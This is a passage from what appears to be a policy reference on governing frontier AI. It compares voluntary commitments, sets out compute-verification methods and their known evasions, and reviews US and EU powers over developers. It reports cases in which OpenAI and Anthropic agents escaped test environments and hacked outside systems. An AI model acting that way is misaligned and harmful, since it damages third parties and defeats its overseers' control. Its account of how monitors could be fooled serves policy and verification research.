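The Kimberley Process's worst weakness is its definition of a conflict diamond, which covers only rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, and so excludes violence by governments themselves. In late 2008 Zimbabwean soldiers seized the Marange diamond fields and, according to Human Rights Watch, killed more than 200 people there. The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange in 2009 but allowed them to resume in November 2011.

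Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left the next month. It also complained that members had failed to deal with illegal diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. Another founding campaigner, the Canadian group IMPACT, left in 2017 because it thought the certificates gave buyers false confidence.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed the same gap in the definition and showed how hard it is for members to reach consensus. Russia mines roughly a third of the world's rough diamonds, mostly through Alrosa, which is majority-owned by federal and regional governments. Ukraine and several Western governments wanted the Kimberley Process to discuss whether sales of these diamonds were funding the war. Russia and a few allies objected, and the 2023 annual meeting ended without an agreed statement. In November 2025 members again failed to agree on a wider definition. By then the G7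 countries and the EU had banned Russian diamonds under their own sanctions laws.

Negotiators could make a similar mistake with AI. An agreement that defined dangerous models as those built by unlicensed companies would leave out a model trained by a defence ministry, just as the definition of conflict diamonds leaves out the Zimbabwean army. If amendments required consensus, that ministry's government could veto any correction.

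The method would also suit only part of the AI industry. Customs officers could check a certificate for each shipment of advanced chips, but not for model weights sent over the internet. Even for chips, the certificate would show only that the export was legal when it took place, not what the buyer did with them afterwards.

### The Seoul commitments

AI companies have already made promises to one another and to foreign governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later.

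Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own limits, and no outside body could decide that it had crossed them.

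By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to the evaluation group METR. Some had missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and delivered it in August.

Companies also disagreed with their critics about what they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

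In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax some of its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, because a developer that holds back alone may lose customers without making the world any safer. But such a policy also means that one careless company can weaken the promises of the others.

Of the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a framework has lasted better than the promise to stop. In 2025 California made publication a legal duty for the largest developers, which moved that part of the commitments from level 0 to level 1.

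### The Paris Call

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Four civil-society organisations also signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

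The totals vary because the declaration stayed open to new signatures, and Macron's count of 18 leaders came later. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs in a way that treaty negotiators would have had to settle before anyone signed. The Dutch text and the one in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian text does not.

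The developers' most concrete promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which a rule limited to public releases would not cover. They also promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to refuse.

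Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise a need for clearer law on who is liable for large-scale harm. All the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, strengthen the reporting of serious incidents, and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

Another clause of the Paris Call requires strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This could matter a great deal in a country whose regulator can block a model's release, but it adds almost nothing in a country without such standards. The Call's strongest obligation therefore depends on national governments, and the Call does not commit any of them to create the standards.

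The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, considers the declaration too weak. CeSIA had argued in an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted an agency like the IAEA to check compliance with agreed limits. Macron's market-access condition would strengthen the declaration considerably, but governments would have to enforce that condition.

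The Paris Call covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments, but fewer of the most important companies signed it. Google, Meta and a Chinese developer signed the Seoul commitments, which included a deadline and a promise to stop in extreme cases.

### Does keeping firms in control mean demanding little?

| Arrangement | What a company must do | What it can lose | Who can block stricter rules |
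|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Follow its contract and accept audits | Its place in the root | Registries and registrars, if they vote together |
| Kimberley Process | Get a certificate for each export of rough diamonds | Legal access to other participants' markets | Any participating government |
| Seoul commitments | Publish safety limits and keep to them | Its reputation | Each company, for itself |
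| Paris Call | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down and follow national standards | Its reputation | Each signatory, for itself |

ICANN is the best evidence that companies can remain in control under demanding rules. A registry must accept audits, get ICANN's approval for new services and let someone else run its business in an emergency if necessary. But these rules protect what registries sell, because customers would pay less for unreliable names. Kimberley Process certificates similarly made diamonds easier to sell to worried customers. Neither scheme limits a company's main business, as a cap on training would for an AI developer. None of these four cases shows companies agreeing to such a limit and keeping to it.

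Developers may still want stricter rules than they would follow alone. If each would accept a limit that bound all its rivals, the obstacle is enforcing it against companies that refuse to sign. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic may have asked the Security Council for common testing standards for this reason. They may also expect to meet such standards more easily than smaller competitors would. In either case, they would need governments to apply the rules to everyone.

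Companies could have more influence over how testers measure a danger than over how much danger is acceptable. Developers know their own systems well, so a joint body could let them help write test methods and incident report formats. Giving them a vote on the limits would be riskier. ICANN spreads the votes of one house across many registries and registrars, but if five frontier developers had a house of their own and every rule needed a majority in it, any three could block a limit on training. Governments could avoid this by setting the limits themselves, but developers would then only advise on the most important decision, much as governments do at ICANN.

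## Whether checking compliance requires holding the chips and models

Each government that accepts a limit on training, whoever sets it, will want to know that the other side's developers are keeping to it. Compliance is hardest to verify when a developer's own government helps it cheat. A company acting alone can falsify a report or split a training run among several cloud providers. A state can also fake electricity records, hide chips on a military base, silence witnesses and tamper with equipment at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) both assume an opponent of this kind.

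The practical version of the argument is right only if catching such a state requires custody of the chips and models. Inspectors would have to check how known chips are being used and find undeclared ones.

### Reports and chip registries

The least intrusive method is to require companies to declare their chips and large training runs. A registry could then track each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. Few suppliers would need monitoring, because only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and thinks a registry would take engineering work but no new research.

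The registry would start out incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably shrink the remainder, but they expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for.

A chip's replies to a server could also help to show where it is. The server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could use another machine to send the reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers a simpler check, video inspection of data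 centres from abroad, and suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty might need later.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to disclose how much computing power they use for AI research and how much for serving customers, with third-party auditors checking the numbers. According to Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

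For a company with a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at the chip speed used earlier. Such an audit could therefore confirm a general slowdown and still miss a frontier training run.

### Satellites and electricity records

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The coolers for 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

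These figures come from open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figures also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state trying to hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would succeed.

How much that matters depends on the treaty's limit. At the same chip speed, 10,000 hidden chips would take three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, more than nine months to reach 10²⁶, and about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A loose cap is much easier to verify than a strict one, though better training methods would make even a small hidden cluster more dangerous each year.

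Satellite monitoring requires no permission from the company or its government. Electricity records are easier to compromise because the state under suspicion may control the utility that provides them.

### Employees

A secret training run needs people to carry it out. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, partly because governments could begin all three with little preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are.

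Suppose each person who knows about a secret violation has a 1% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year is about 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. The 1% is made up, and a state could lower it by threatening insiders' families. Relying on insiders will also become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to know.

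### Inspectors and sensors

Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips, installing cameras and making sure that no chips left the building. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also need a way to tell which it was doing.

In one method, the developer logs everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun random samples of that work on a separate cluster. The results have to match, and the logged work has to account for all the chips' time. Both governments would have to trust that the cluster wouldn't leak the developer's secrets, and such a cluster would be difficult to build.

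*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours a cruder method, limiting the connections between chips. Chips would be split into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. However, some newer training methods exchange data much less often. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that synchronised once every 38 minutes.

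Sensors may offer a third way to check compliance. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current going into an AI chip and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it using five methods. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

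The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that an operator who secretly trained a model during the initial recording could cause the detector to classify training as normal. Someone the other government trusts would need to be present during that recording.

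Engineers are now trying such methods on real equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which intercepts the data passing between chips in a rack of H200s and repeats some of the work. Amodo develops this technology, so it has an interest in its success. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs test racks that a government-funded team tries to fool. The team publishes its results even when a method fails. Both firms are working with racks, which are much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

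### Features built into chips

A chip could count its own operations, or stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034.

The security features in today's H100 were designed for cloud computing and do not protect the chip from physical attack. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. The state would do better to have a secret flaw built into every chip at the factory, so China might distrust American-designed chips and the United States Chinese ones. Ansari argues that the aim should be chips that show signs of tampering, as a nuclear inspector's seal does.

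A counter only supplies information, whereas a remote off-switch gives whoever holds its key control over the hardware. If a public body holds the key, the chips are at level 3 on the control scale. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that can both check compliance and punish violations, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Proof without disclosure

Some methods could let a developer prove a fact about a model while keeping the model secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a prototype called FlashProve. The developer first commits to a particular set of weights and can then prove mathematically that a given answer came from those weights.

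Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving inference at 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would be very expensive, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only about 7% to 10% to the cost. The proofs would still not show what the developer's other chips were doing.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes proving that chips run only approved models, which would help to enforce a pause, from checking training itself, which is probably harder but would let some training continue. To check training, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices that could show that a training run stayed within agreed limits and passed agreed tests, without revealing its exact size or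 scores. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of these devices in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

The table sums up the methods. The levels are this reference's own judgement.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 | Levels on the control scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and registries | Declared chips and runs, and chips that go missing | Could start soon | Knowledge 1; chips 1, or 2 if moving them needs approval |
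| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Work above about 10 megawatts if nobody hides the site | Knowledge 3 |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything employees know | Could start soon | Knowledge 3 |
| Inspectors and cameras | The number and location of chips | Ready | Knowledge 3; chips 2 |
| Sensors and repeated work | Whether known chips are training a model | Small pilots | Knowledge 3; chips 2 |
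| Features built into chips | How much work a chip has done | Years away | Knowledge 3; chips 3 with a public off-switch |
| Proof without disclosure | One agreed fact about a model or run | Prototype for answers, research for training | Knowledge 1, but the company cannot falsify its report |

### More access when the technology is immature

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If the United States and China agreed on a cap next year, each would probably want its inspectors in the other's large data centres, with cameras on the chips and restrictions on the cables. Technology can also often make up for limited access. With reliable sensors and proofs, the same cap might need only occasional visits.

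A complete pause in training would be harsher. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, expects that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the last resort. A public body that orders a company to keep its chips switched off is directing their use, which is level 3. The practical version of the argument is therefore at least partly right for a strict ban that rivals signed now.

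Governments could check compliance with many other agreements without holding the chips and models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others with major investment. Baker and colleagues are more guarded about the technical methods, which they think a state could probably evade until engineers make substantial progress.

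Taking over every declared data centre would not help a government with the hardest problem, which is finding a rival's hidden ones. Nor would it reassure the rival, who suspects that government of cheating. The rival wants access for its own inspectors, and a private owner can provide that if the law requires it.

### Protecting weights from spies

Even without inspections, developers have a reason to work closely with their governments. A frontier model's weights are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and few companies can keep out a determined state. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

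A company trying to reach that level would want help that only a government can give, such as classified intelligence about attackers and thorough background checks on staff. The government would probably attach conditions. It might decide who could work on the model, where the weights could be stored and which foreigners could invest.

American defence contractors already work under such conditions. Lockheed Martin is a private company, but it needs government clearance for the buildings and employees that handle secret work. Similar rules would put an AI developer's weights at level 2, and the weights would move to level 3 if officials classified them and controlled every copy.

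The pressure to protect models from theft would exist without a treaty, so it belongs in the baseline, but a treaty could strengthen or weaken it. Foreign inspectors might include spies, and a cap on training would keep today's best model near the top for longer, so a stolen copy would hold its value. But some verification methods would make theft harder. For example, if a link were limited to one megabyte a second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take almost 12 days to copy out.

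### What ships' surveyors can teach

Governments can leave some of the checking to private bodies. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires each country to ensure that surveyors inspect the ships flying its flag. Most countries delegate much of this work to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that also set technical standards for ships. A society can issue a ship's safety certificates in the government's name, but the government remains answerable for them.

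The shipowner chooses and pays the society, and can look for a more lenient one. In December 1999 the *Erika*, an ageing tanker certified by the Italian society RINA, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later convicted RINA over negligence. The EU has since given the European Commission power to fine societies and withdraw their recognition.

Other countries can check a certified ship for themselves. When it enters port, local officials can board it and detain it if it is unsafe. European and Canadian authorities also publish figures on how each society's certified ships perform. A model running in a data centre abroad doesn't come to the inspecting country, so a treaty would have to give that country's officials a right to visit the data centre.

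### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators have recently gained much closer access to frontier developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluation group METR now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

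A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Outsiders could learn a great deal from these arrangements without any government gaining power over the companies. But the arrangements are voluntary, and evaluators would be unlikely to discover a project that the company or the state had hidden. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones.

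A Chinese official would have further reasons for doubt, because all four organisations are American or British, the redacted passages might be the ones that mattered, and Washington could press the organisations to keep quiet. American officials would have at least as much reason to distrust a Chinese auditor. Conflict between states has already divided private inspectors in shipping, where the leading association of classification societies expelled its Russian member soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

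Rivals may find it easier to agree on tests that either side can repeat. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold records of what their models do, and favours replicable tests by third parties. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to develop verification tools that both countries would trust. Each government could more easily accept a sensor that its own engineers had helped to build and had tried to break than a report from the other side's auditors.

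## How much control states already hold without a treaty

Governments already have considerable power over AI developers, so the effect of a treaty is only what it adds to that power. The EU has written its powers into a statute but has barely used them. The US government intervened several times in 2026, mostly without a statute written for the purpose.

### What American law allows

No federal agency has the job of supervising frontier developers. A president who wants a developer to do something has to rely on laws that Congress passed for other reasons.

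The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used that power in his executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

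The US Defense Production Act probably could not force a developer to change its product. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that it does not sell a model without the usual restrictions. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

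Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and since November 2026 they also cover some data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. They are much weaker at home, because a company in Texas needs no export licence to train a model there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most capable unpublished models abroad. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

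The government is also a customer, so it can stop buying from a developer. Two laws let the defence secretary exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying.

None of these laws authorises a takeover. In the steel case of 1952, Truman's lawyers argued that the president could run the mills because the country was at war, but the Supreme Court rejected this six to three. Congress had considered including a power of seizure in a 1947 law on strikes and decided against it. Later courts have treated Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion as the main guide, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's authorisation, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest against Congress's will.

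A US president who wanted to seize OpenAI's data centres would have no obvious statute to rely on. If a treaty called for custody of data centres and Congress passed a law to carry it out, that law would provide the authority. A badly drafted treaty could therefore make a takeover easier than it is now.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best record of the year's main dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.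 Both restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see directly how the department used the model.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile because, as the court later observed, using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label meant that it was a danger.

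Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The formal designations followed within days.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She blocked both Trump's ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

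The government won the other case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation because it was reluctant to manage military supplies during a war. On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the designation, two to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation.

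Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in mid-November.

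The government could hurt Anthropic badly without gaining control of it. The company put its losses in the billions of dollars, but it kept its two restrictions and its weights, and went on training models. A developer with many other customers can survive losing the government as a customer. In September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus still pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially more dangerous than the loss of government sales, because the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power also sell to the military.

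### Voluntary review before release

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was deciding what to do about models that are good at hacking. In April, Anthropic had declined to release one such model, Mythos, to the public and had given it only to selected organisations. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, compares the May draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

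Under the US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

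Companies may still feel they have little choice. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the NSA's evidence is classified and the order sets no standard for the agency's decision, so a developer has little chance of contesting it. The Cairo Review describes reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before a major launch, whatever the order provides. Legally, the order leaves release decisions at level 0 on the control scale. If developers think they would lose contracts or goodwill by refusing, those decisions are closer to level 1.

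### The restriction on Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. The government then directed a temporary restriction on access to it. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or details. Press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted them. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions.

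This was level 2 in practice, very soon after an order that disclaimed any licensing system. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision, and that nobody has settled who has the authority to delay a model. Under a licensing law, Anthropic could at least have known which official was responsible, what that official had to show, and where to appeal.

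Amazon's reported role also complicates the choice between firms and states. A cloud company can see some of what its customers do with a model and can cut off access quickly. If officials act on its warnings, it has some influence over which models stay available, even though it may sell a competing product.

### Public shareholdings

In early June Trump also expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies. His administration had taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, largely in exchange for grants the government had already promised, without asking for a board seat. A stake of that size in OpenAI would leave ownership far below level 3.

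A "golden share" would give the government more power for less money. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single special share that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer might let the government veto the sale of the company or the transfer of its weights. That would put both decisions at level 2, while private investors kept all the profits. So far, both ideas have only been discussed for AI developers.

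### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

By September the government had stronger reasons to act. AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and broken into Australia's public health system portal. They had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions into the US sites until outside researchers found them.

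On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the commitment asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside auditors would assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review the reports.

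Trump called the one-page Joint Commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be. The agreement therefore changes nothing on the control scale, and the government still relies on what the companies choose to tell it.

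The joint commitment may still matter if it leads to further action. Its text leaves room for later laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commitment only a start. Basu reports that Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027.

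### Who could block a model under the bills

Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, Duball reports, but several proposals would give the government clearer powers.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Officials who strongly suspected a model could help build a biological weapon, but could not yet prove it, would therefore have to let the company release the model. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

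Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

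The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is still formally before Congress. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model. A more recent draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

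| Measure | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No one, since taking part is voluntary | Not applicable |
| Joint Commitment | The developer | The developer's own judgement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's November outline | The government, even before training | A risky training run |
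| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Department of Energy, indirectly | Refusal to take part in testing |

Of these, only Amodei's outline would give the government a say over training. The treaty proposals from MIRI, Scholefield and colleagues, Trager, and Belfield all include that power in their mature form. If Congress granted it by law first, a treaty would change less for American developers.

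US state legislatures already regulate frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. A federal law that overrode California's could remove even these duties.

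### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives one public body, the European Commission, most of the powers that American officials have had to improvise. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

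The duties those penalties enforce begin before release. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

If the Commission suspects a problem, it can first demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

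The Act does not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, so the Commission would normally intervene afterwards. Its orders apply only within the EU market, so OpenAI could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it in the United States. The Act also excludes military and national-security uses, and member states' governments, not the Commission, buy most of Europe's weapons. This may partly explain why, as Constantin (2026) remarks in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe.

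The Commission may soon use the new powers for the first time against leading developers. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

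However, the Act may not cover what went wrong, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can remove a model from sale but can do little about an unreleased one that escapes from a laboratory. The Commission could reply that developers must manage the risks of models they already sell in Europe, including when they test those models further.

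### The baseline on the control scale

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. The scores are judgements, especially where officials have a power they have hardly used.

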